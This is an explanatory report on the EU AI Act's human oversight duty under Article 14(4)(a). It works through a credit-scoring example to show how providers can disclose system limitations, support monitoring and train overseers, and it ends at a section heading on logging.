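# Helping Overseers Understand and Monitor High-Risk AI Systems: Article 14(4)(a) of the EU AI Act

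## What Article 14(4)(a) requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. Its strictest product requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in credit scoring, hiring or medical devices. One of these requirements is human oversight, set out in Article 14. People must be able to monitor a high-risk system while it is in use, and to correct or stop it when it threatens someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

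The Act divides the work between two kinds of organisation. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both. The deployer assigns oversight to natural persons, whom this report calls overseers.

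Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk, gives the wording as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under point (a), overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and "duly monitor its operation", including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Under the other four points, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. Much of this depends on point (a), because an overseer who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to halt the system.

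### The wording, phrase by phrase

The sentence that introduces the five points requires the system to reach the deployer "in such a way that" overseers "are enabled" to do these things. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this, as for the other product requirements. The duty therefore covers the system and what comes with it, such as the screens, warnings and instructions for use (the information that the provider must supply to deployers). Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before release, where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A chart of daily approval rates inside the scoring software would be a built-in measure. An instruction that the bank should have a second person reassess fifty files a week would be a measure for the deployer, but the provider would still have to work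 out beforehand that fifty is a sensible number.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five points. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) conclude from it that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, and that someone has to assess each system separately. Under Article 14(3), that assessment depends on the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. A scoring system that refuses loans without further review needs more extensive measures than one that gives a loan officer a second opinion. In Sterz and colleagues' view, this flexibility creates legal uncertainty, and point (a) is especially loose. Point (e) specifies a stop button, whereas the understanding of limitations required by point (a) could mean almost anything from a paragraph in a manual to a week's training.

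"Properly understand" seems to be a weaker replacement for "fully understand", which the Commission's 2021 proposal appears to have required of overseers. Nobody can follow an opaque model's route from input to output by inspecting it, so even the people who built it cannot fully understand it, let alone a bank employee. The legislators settled for "properly" and so accepted that people will oversee systems they do not fully understand. Sterz and colleagues similarly read the final wording as requiring the overseer to grasp the system's limitations, though not necessarily all its details. The concession was sensible, and I think most engineers would agree, but it had a drawback.

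The older standard would have been clear but impossible to meet. "Properly" sets no fixed level of understanding, and the provider is the first to choose one.

The word "relevant" narrows the task in a helpful way. Article 14(2) states the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse, so the relevant limitations are those that bear on such risks. A bank's overseer needs to know that the provider tested the system on very few self-employed applicants. The number of parameters in the model is of no use to her. (Article 13(3) governs what the provider must disclose.)

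"Duly monitor its operation" in point (a) covers what the system does over weeks and across thousands of cases. Point (d), on overriding the system, is narrower because it concerns "any particular situation". Point (a) arguably covers the system's inputs as well, since it is hard to see how anyone could duly monitor a system's operation without looking at what goes into it. Sterz and colleagues correctly object that Article 14(4) never mentions the input, although understanding it can matter as much as understanding the output.

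The overseer should also be able to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, none of which the Act defines. The definitions in Article 3, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (an archived copy of the 2024 text) reproduces, offer some help with the third. "Performance" means the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose, and testing data serve to confirm the "expected performance" before release. Unexpected performance would then be a departure, in use, from what the provider's tests led people to expect, and an overseer can detect it only if the expected performance has been stated. The other two terms have to be read in their ordinary sense. An anomaly is something out of the ordinary, such as a sudden run of very high scores, and may turn out to be harmless. A dysfunction is a part that does not work as its designers intended, such as a data feed that delivers blanks. The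 three categories overlap, but distinguishing them matters little because the overseer should be able to detect all of them.

### Detection, or only the means to detect

Judging by the wording of Article 14(4)(a), a provider does not break the law simply because a failure slips past the overseer. The provider must enable people to monitor the system "in view of" detecting failures, which describes the purpose of the monitoring and does not require that every failure be detected. Article 14(5), by contrast, does require a specific outcome. For certain remote biometric identification systems, it requires measures that "ensure" that the deployer takes no action on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement and migration.

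But Article 14(1) also requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee, so the provider cannot meet the duty with paperwork alone. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a threshold that measures meet only if they are capable of achieving their objective, which is to reduce risk. A warning light that no one can see from the desk does not help anyone detect a failure. The most defensible reading is therefore that the provider owes means that work for the people who will use them. One missed failure is weak evidence that the provider fell short, but if ten trained loan officers all overlook the same kind of error, the provider can hardly maintain that its design enabled them to find it.

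The Act sets no limit on how many misses are acceptable. Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to settle what effectiveness means, and call this one of the courts' key tasks in the coming years. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the general duty on AI literacy and added that providers and deployers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. It attached no such disclaimer to Article 14. A provider might argue that none was necessary, because "enabled" already falls short of a guarantee. Even so, the softer literacy rule is not the measure of what overseers must understand under Article 14.

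### Failures in one case and failures across many

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a credit-scoring system to score 1,000 loan applications a day. The bank learns whether a borrower repaid only after 12 months. This true outcome is called the label, and the bank can judge the system's output against it. By the time the first labels arrive, the system has scored about 365,000 applications.

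Suppose the system mistakes an applicant's annual income of €24,000 for monthly income and gives an excellent score to someone who cannot afford the loan. This is a case-level failure, meaning a wrong or unsupported output in one case that a person reviewing the case might notice. An attentive overseer who opens the file and reads the payslip can see the mistake the same day, without waiting for the label.

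Now suppose that 100 of each day's applicants are under 25, and that a change in a data source cuts the system's approval rate for them from 50% to 40%. The system now refuses ten young people a day whom it would have approved before, and every refusal comes with a plausible score. An overseer who reads 20 randomly drawn files a day will see about two from applicants under 25, with an average of one approval a day among them before the change and 0.8 after it. She could miss that difference however carefully she reads. A count of all approvals by age group would show the drop within days.

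The second fault is a system-level failure, which shows only across many cases. Falling accuracy is another, as are worse results for one group, which are the kind of risk to fundamental rights that Article 14(2) covers. Point (a) concerns the system's operation as well as its individual outputs, so a provider that gives overseers just a screen for reviewing files, even an excellent one, has equipped them for only part of their task.

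### Who monitors what

The overseer is not alone in this. The Act has three layers of monitoring, and they differ in what each party can see.

The overseer works while the system is in use, with whatever the provider has built and the deployer has set up. In the example, she sees today's applications and scores and perhaps some running totals, but not whether applicants repay.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring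 duty by complying with those rules, so the credit example falls partly under banking law. The provider must still comply with Article 14, because this rule concerns only the deployer's monitoring.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect and analyse performance data once the system is on the market so that it can tell when the system needs correcting. A provider with twenty client banks has the widest view of the system, and the person closest to the applicants has the narrowest, so the provider could spot a fault too faint for any one bank to see. But the provider is also the furthest from the outcomes and depends on the banks for much of the data, especially the labels.

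All three draw on logs, the automatic records of events that Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be capable of producing. Their stated uses include the deployer's monitoring and the provider's post-market monitoring. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, but the period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and financial institutions keep theirs under banking rules. Six months would be too short for credit scoring, because a bank that deleted its logs at that point would have no record of the scores to compare with the first labels when they arrived half a year later.

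### What makes an overseer effective

Good data do not make a good overseer by themselves. Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions, which they hold to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A bank employee whose objections the loan software ignores has none.
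- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull shift may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, and has no stronger motive to look away.

In their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. Appointing an overseer as a scapegoat therefore does not make that person responsible for catching failures they could not have known about.

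Point (a) and point (c), which covers interpreting the output, correspond to epistemic access. Points (d) and (e) correspond to causal power and self-control, while fitting intentions have hardly any counterpart in the Act. Epistemic access requires the overseer to know enough to do her job, though she may be unsure or even ignorant about some things. This is as good an explanation of "properly understand" as anyone has offered.

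The paper also shows that the provider controls little of this. Sterz and colleagues discuss 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and link 14 of them to epistemic access. Only four of those 14 are features of the system's design: whether overseers can adapt the system or its interface, whether they can understand its workings, whether its inputs and outputs come in a form that people can interpret, and whether it preselects outputs for review. The other ten concern the overseer or the workplace, such as training, expertise, fatigue and time pressure, and are largely up to the deployer. Even if the provider did everything right, the bank could undo that work by giving each overseer eight seconds per file. The links rest on argument and earlier research, and Sterz and colleagues call for empirical work on some of them, so the number of factors in each group doesn't measure the group's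 importance.

Sterz and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly than the law does in one respect. They treat monitoring system performance as an additional task that an overseer may have, outside human oversight itself, but Article 14(4)(a) includes "unexpected performance" among the things overseers should be able to detect.

A more recent proposal leaves room for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human roles by what would happen without the human. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the system decides by default and she can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations consciously and to intervene if necessary, is in a position to do so, and thereby serves to reduce AI-induced risks substantially.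 They leave open how much reduction is substantial, since there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

A loan officer who must click "approve" before any loan goes out is therefore not an overseer merely because of the click. If she approves whatever the system recommends, the bank has no oversight, even though a human is involved. A colleague who approves no loans but reviews the logs every week and can have the system adjusted may well be an overseer. Baum and Laux expressly count such periodic review as oversight, though it comes too late for the decisions already taken.

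But in many banks the two will be the same person, and the Act clearly allows for this, since point (b) singles out systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. Baum and Laux accept the double role but treat it as a design problem, because someone who runs a process loses the distance needed to judge it. One remedy they suggest is to layer oversight, so that one person watches individual decisions in real time, another reviews aggregate patterns, and a third checks compliance with legal and internal rules. In the credit example, the loan officer would look for misread incomes and someone in the risk department would look for the fall in approvals among the young. Article 14 does not prescribe this arrangement, and Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms. Still, layering suits the two kinds of failure well, and a provider that has it in mind will design two different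 displays.

### Dates, fines and unfinished standards

These requirements do not bind providers yet. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, and the Digital Omnibus moved the dates. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. It also warns companies against counting on a further delay, because the legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on when standards are ready.

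A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore spend years using a scoring system that went on the market in November 2027 without its provider having any duty under Article 14. The recital on this rule gives no threshold for a "significant" change, so it is debatable whether retraining the model on new data would count. A second exception may apply to products under Annex I. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, which include the human oversight requirements.

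Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms. A small provider with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000. Fines for prohibited practices are higher, at up to €35 million or 7%.

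Technical standards should eventually give providers firmer guidance, but the one on human oversight is still a draft. Draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* now lists it as "Part 1: Logging", with a public enquiry from 28 May 2026. Human oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, on which the German standards institute took comments until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That draft may be published quickly, because the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to allow publication without a final formal vote after a positive enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that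 the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity with Article 17 on quality management. It gives them no such presumption for Article 14. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26, but sets no date. It also requires guidance on post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The 2026 guidance that Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists up to July covers classification, general-purpose AI and transparency. The draft on classification mentions oversight only to say that putting a human into the process does not stop a system from being high-risk, according to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

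## Telling overseers what the system can and cannot do

Overseers have to learn a system's limits from someone who has tested it, normally the provider. The loan officer in the credit example cannot learn them on the job during her first 12 months, because she sees no repayment outcomes in that time. The provider has its test results before release. It must disclose them in terms she can act on, and then someone must make sure she learns them.

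### What Article 13 requires the provider to disclose

Article 13 sets the minimum content of the instructions for use (the current text is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, on its AI Act Service Desk). The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand them. It is hard to make them both concise and complete. A complete account of a scoring model's tests might run to sixty pages, which nobody in a branch office will read. The sensible solution is to give the overseer a summary of a page or two, with the full results attached.

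The core of the article is point (b) of paragraph 3, which lists seven items on the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. The table pairs each item with what the bank's overseer would need from it.

| Item of Article 13(3)(b) | What the provider must state | What the overseer needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | The intended purpose | Which loans and applicants the system is for, so that she notices when a colleague runs a business loan through a consumer model |
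| (ii) | The level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, the metrics, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level | A figure for normal performance, without which she cannot call anything unexpected |
| (iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The situations in which she should stop and look |
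| (iv) | Where applicable, the system's technical means of explaining its output | What the reasons on her screen are, and how far she can trust them |
| (v) | When appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | The applicants for whom the system does worse |
| (vi) | When appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | What a valid entry looks like (annual income, not monthly) and which applicants the data hardly covered |
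| (vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | What a score of 620 means for the decision in front of her |

The Act requires the first three items without qualification. It requires the others, including results by group, only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A provider might decide that a breakdown by group is not appropriate for its product, but this would be hard to defend for a system that judges individual people.

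The rest of paragraph 3 covers more practical matters. Point (a) covers the provider's identity and contact details, so the bank knows whom to tell when an overseer finds something odd. Point (c) covers changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Point (e) covers computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates. An overseer should be able to tell from (c) and (e) when her knowledge of the system is about to go out of date. Point (f) covers the means of collecting, storing and interpreting logs, where relevant. The list does not mention how well people do the same task unaided, which an overseer would want to know when considering whether to overrule the system. The provider can add this information, because the list is only a minimum.

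All of this information goes to the deployer, whereas Article 14(4) concerns the individual overseers. In a bank, the instructions may well pass from procurement to the legal department to IT and go no further. Article 13 does not require anyone to show them to the loan officer who oversees the system, so a provider could fully comply with that article while she knows nothing about the system's limits.

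Point (d) can help close this gap because it requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, which can include measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider can therefore write a one-page summary and a short exercise for overseers, and name both as an oversight measure that the bank must put in place before anyone starts work. The provider is better placed than the bank to condense the sixty pages, because the bank did not run the tests and may leave out a crucial line.

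### How the Spanish supervisor reads point (a)

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published practical guidance on both articles. Its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) lists measures for each point of Article 14. The guide grew out of Spain's pilot of a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities work through compliance together. It is not binding, and AESIA intends to revise it in light of the Digital Omnibus.

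For point (b), on automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment. For points (d) and (e), it recommends deciding how far a person must take part in each decision. For point (a), its only recommendation is to apply the measures its transparency guide gives for Article 13(3)(b). AESIA quotes the duty to monitor in full but comments only on the duty to understand. It wants overseers to understand the system "in detail", which is rather more than the Act's "properly".

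The transparency guide, which AESIA (2025) revised on the same day, gives some good advice on helping people understand a system. It recommends adapting the language to each kind of reader. In its example of a system that grants financial aid to families, the officials who award the aid receive information in plain language, the technicians receive it in technical terms, and the families receive reasons for the decision. This helps narrow the gap between deployer and overseer. The guide also recommends letting people move from the system's overall criteria to its decisions on a group of similar families, and then to its decision on one family. A third measure is to show what would have changed the result, for example that the system would have granted aid if the application had included a dependent relative.

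The guide is weaker on results by group. AESIA recommends checking the data for fairness and giving people tools for comparing groups, and its outline for the instructions has entries for accuracy and potential biases. But the guide does not ask for an error rate and a sample size for each group. In the aid example, the system learned from decades of data on mostly traditional families, and AESIA responds by requiring equal treatment for single-parent families and other newer types of family. This aim is sound, but the official using the system needs to know whether the system achieves it.

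The reference to the transparency guide covers some of the monitoring. For the item on accuracy, AESIA recommends that the provider define metrics, validate them in final tests and specify minimum values for use in operation. If a metric falls below its minimum, it may be necessary to retrain or stop the system. This addresses "unexpected performance" if someone can calculate the metric, but a bank that waits 12 months for labels has no current accuracy figure to compare with the minimum. A provider that followed only the advice on point (a) would inform its overseers well but give them little help in detecting anomalies and dysfunctions. Elsewhere in the oversight guide, under Article 14(1), AESIA calls for a monitoring interface but acknowledges that such interfaces are usually at a very early stage.

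### From a test result to a usable limitation

A usable description of a limitation covers when it applies, how large the problem is, how sure the provider is of that, and what the overseer should do. Conditions of use are the easiest part to get right, because the provider can state them in terms of facts visible in the file. For example, a loan officer can check in a few seconds whether an application fits "consumer loans between €1,000 and €50,000, for applicants whose income comes from employment", but not whether it fits "typical retail customers".

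Results by group need more care because the groups that matter most are often small. Suppose the provider in the credit example tested the system on 50 applicants with little or no credit history ("thin-file" applicants). (All numbers in this example are invented.) The system judged 45 of them (90%) correctly, meaning it would have approved those who repaid and refused those who did not. Another 50 applicants would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it might be.

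One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of tests. The system would misjudge 21 in every 100 thin-file applicants at the lower end of the interval, and 4 at the upper end. If the provider had tested 500 such applicants and the system had judged 450 correctly, the interval would have been 87% to 92%.

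Suppose also that the system judged 92% of all other applicants correctly. If the provider wrote that it found no significant difference between the groups, this would be true but misleading, because a test on 50 people could easily miss a large difference. The provider could also make the opposite mistake and treat a chance result as a real difference. If it reports on 20 groups, on average one of the 20 intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so one alarming result among many needs a second test before anyone bases a policy on it.

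Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose the system would have refused seven of the 50 thin-file applicants, but four of those seven repaid their loans. It would also have approved one person who defaulted. With five errors, the system is still 90% accurate, but more than half of its refusals were wrong. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, with 46 correct decisions out of 50. Because there were only seven refusals, the 95% interval for the share that were wrong is wide, from about 25% to 84%. Even 25% would be a good reason for a loan officer to double-check the system's refusals.

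Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, use the term "behaviour descriptions" for details of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases, such as that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. They derive three principles from earlier research. A description should be actionable, meaning it helps people decide whether and how to override the system. It should be simple enough to remember. It should also be significant, covering only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

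A typical vague limitation in a manual might read:

> Performance may be reduced for applicants with limited credit history.

It is accurate, but a loan officer can do nothing with it. She does not know who counts as having a limited history, how much worse the system does, or what she should do about it. A better version would be:

> We tested the system on 50 thin-file applicants (people with no credit account older than 12 months) who had received loans. It classified 45 correctly (90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%). It would have refused seven, four of whom repaid. If the system refuses a thin-file applicant, you should not rely on the score. You should read the applicant's last six months of bank statements and decide for yourself.

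The phrase "who had received loans" matters because nobody knows whether the applicants banks rejected would have repaid. The new version is about seven times as long as the old one, so a page has room for only a handful of limitations at this level of detail. The provider should choose which ones to include based on how much harm an error would do and how often the case comes up.

Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why a provider might not simply fix a known problem. Developers who fix one failure often find that the model starts to fail elsewhere, and the data needed may be expensive or hard to obtain. In credit scoring, few thin-file applicants received loans in the past, so there are few outcomes to learn from. The limitation may therefore remain in the system's documentation for years.

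Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) offer a template for the layout of such a page in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their "human-AI card" lists the system's input, output, training data and objective, its average accuracy, the average accuracy of people without it, and its results for subgroups. They regard this as the bare minimum people should know before working with an AI model. The card for a system that looks for traffic lights in blurred road images listed an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 72% for people. The system was right for 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, but only 62% of those with one to four. The card had no sample sizes or confidence intervals, which a provider should add.

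### What people can learn from experience

Some providers may hope that overseers will learn the system's weaknesses by using it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people form a mental model of an AI system, meaning their beliefs about when it is right and when it errs. They hired workers through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a game set on an assembly line. In each round, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label an object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned nothing.

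The researchers set the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. In one version, it failed on every small circle. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the bottom quarter by performance to remove careless participants.

Workers learned as the game went on, and the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank on average. One worker first concluded that Marvin failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45. Workers did better when Marvin's errors followed a single rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed a pair of rules, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Patterns without exceptions were easier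 to learn than patterns that held only most of the time, and scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

The workers saw after every round whether they had been right, yet they needed dozens of rounds to learn a pattern with two features. The bank's loan officer waits a year for the result of an approval and never learns the result of a refusal. A loan application also has far more than three features, and a credit model's errors rarely follow a rule without exceptions. She would be unlikely to discover the thin-file problem herself, so the provider should tell her about it explicitly.

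Bansal and colleagues argue that, when choosing a model, developers should look beyond accuracy and prefer models whose errors people can learn to predict. AESIA's transparency guide similarly recommends the simplest model that meets the objectives, and its examples use decision trees and linear regressions. But a simple model's errors do not necessarily follow a simple pattern, so the provider still has to examine them. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI errors.

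### When an update overturns what people have learned

An overseer who knows a system's limits may be worse off after the system improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion study, used the same game with 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. At that rate, a worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 cents minus 0.2 × 16 cents). After 75 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the errors kept to the old pattern. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares before, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group received an incompatible update, which reduced errors overall but introduced some where Marvin had been reliable.

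The compatible update improved the workers' results, but the incompatible one left them with lower scores than no update would have, because they kept trusting Marvin where it now failed and had to learn its pattern of failures again.

To measure the problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that the updated model still gets right every case the old one got right. The researchers then trained models on real data from three fields, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For credit risk, the larger training set made the models clearly better, but the compatibility scores were 0.66 for a logistic regression and 0.63 for a small neural network. The new models got wrong about a third of the cases that the old ones got right. One model that predicted deaths in hospital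 scored 0.40. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is much larger than most updates in practice, so a commercial product should do better, but the experiment shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility.

Even an update with a high compatibility score can leave an overseer with a lot to relearn. Suppose that an update raises the accuracy of the bank's scoring system from 90% to 92%, with a compatibility score of 0.97. Of 1,000 applications a day, the old version judged 900 correctly, and the new version still gets 873 of those right. It also corrects 47 former errors, bringing the total to 920 correct judgements. The bank gains 20 correct judgements a day, but 27 of the day's errors are new, and they occur in cases where the loan officers had good reason to trust the system.

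The provider can reduce the damage during training. Bansal and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

Here L is the ordinary penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ_c sets the weight of that extra penalty. In tests on the three fields, a moderate weight made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but full compatibility caused a large loss. The provider can also publish a short note with each update that lists the kinds of case that have become less reliable. Article 13(3)(c) does not clearly require such a note, since it covers only changes that the provider determined in advance. But "properly understand" must mean understanding the version in use, and overseers cannot do that with only a list of limitations for last year's model.

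### Whether telling people about errors helps

Cabrera and colleagues tested what happens when people receive a description of an AI's weak spots. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers together with behaviour descriptions. Everyone labelled 30 items. The simulated AI got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only three of the ten items in two weak subgroups. The descriptions appeared beside those ten items and gave the AI's accuracy for items of that type.

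People with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds. They were not significantly more accurate on the satellite images, perhaps because people were already about 90% accurate without help. But people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers. This second comparison is the relevant one for an overseer, who has the system's output in any case. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

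People working alone could tell red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers did worse because they followed its mistakes, and the descriptions undid that harm. With the fake reviews, the descriptions brought no significant improvement on the weak subgroups. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. If an AI is right only 20% of the time and there are two possible answers, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. People did not work this out for themselves, which is a strong reason to include the action to take when describing a limitation, as the thin-file version does.

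Cabrera and colleagues also report that people relied more on the AI for items without a description. This helped in their experiment, where the AI was 95% accurate on those items, but it could be dangerous in a bank, where a loan officer may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the score is sound. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the woodpecker finding, but a provider would do well to state on the page that the list of limitations is incomplete.

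### Practice as well as paper

Mozannar and colleagues went further and taught people the weak spots before they started work. Their software searches for regions of the data where people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model then describes each region. In each lesson, participants first solve an example from the region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description, see how well people and the AI do there, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier study by the same group, participants had to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed better than the rest.

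The main test used the blurred road images, with 50 people in each condition and 20 images per person. People who worked with the AI but had no lessons were 77.2% accurate, slightly below people alone (78.5%) and the AI alone (79.0%). People who had taken the lessons reached 82.6%. The difference from the group without lessons was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Adding on-screen advice about when to use the AI did not help further.

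Everyone in the experiment, including the people without lessons, started by reading the human-AI card, which gave the AI's average accuracy and its results by subgroup. The people without lessons still did no better with the AI than people did alone. The improvement came with practice. If this carries over to credit scoring, a provider will need to do more than send out a page of limitations, even an excellent one.

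The lessons may not help with every task. In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model since replaced by far stronger ones. The lessons made no difference (74.4% correct with them, 75.0% without). Mozannar and colleagues point to the wide gap between the AI's score alone (72.9%) and people's (52.8%), and to the model's explanations, which often included statements of uncertainty. Lessons add less when the AI is much better than the person at the task, or when its output already shows where it is uncertain.

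The participants in these studies were all online workers who did tasks with known right answers in short sessions. Professional overseers have more expertise and more at stake, but they also work with the same system for months and may forget what they learned in the first week. The studies support using examples to teach people a system's specific weak spots, but they don't show how long the effect lasts.

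### A comprehension check, and who must train

A provider can find out quite cheaply whether the page and the lessons have worked. A short check should consist of cases, since a person may be able to recite "90% for thin-file applicants" without knowing what to do when one sits across the desk. For the credit system, the cases might include the following:

- The system refuses an applicant whose only credit account is four months old. (Do not rely on the score. Read the bank statements.)
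- The file shows an annual income of €2,000, and the payslip shows €2,000 a month. (Correct the entry and run the score again.)
- The owner of a bakery wants a loan for a new oven and has an excellent score. (Ignore the score, because the system is for consumer loans.)
- The system refuses an applicant with ten years of credit history, and no listed limitation applies. (Give the score its normal weight.)
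- The provider installed a new version last night. (Read the update note before relying on the old list of limitations.)

Without the fourth case, someone who distrusts every score would pass with full marks. If each case offers a choice of whether to rely on the score, a person who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and about a 1% chance of getting at least nine. A check of ten cases with a pass mark of nine is hard to pass by luck and takes perhaps 15 minutes. It measures only whether the overseer knows the system's limits. Finding out whether she would notice a failure on a busy afternoon requires a different test.

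Under Article 26, the deployer must train the loan officer, and she should not oversee the system until she can pass the check. AESIA's oversight guide recommends training plans for everyone who works with a high-risk system, covering its design measures, monitoring interface, governance and risk management. It also recommends an evaluation to confirm that people have absorbed the material, and special attention when a new version arrives. The provider supplies guidance on governance while the system is in use, and the deployer adapts it to its own organisation.

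The provider and the bank can divide the work on the comprehension check in the same way. The provider should write it, because only the provider knows the test results, and the bank should run it, keep the answers and repeat it after each significant update. If one loan officer in twenty gets the thin-file case wrong, that officer needs another lesson, but if ten do, the wording is probably at fault and the bank should send the results to the provider so that it can rewrite the page.

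## Measuring performance while the system is in use

Suppose the instructions for use state that the credit-scoring system judges 92% of applicants correctly. Article 15 of the Act, in AGORA's copy, requires the provider to design the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Someone should therefore be able to check whether the 92% still holds in month seven, for example, but this is hard to do in the credit example.

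### What to log

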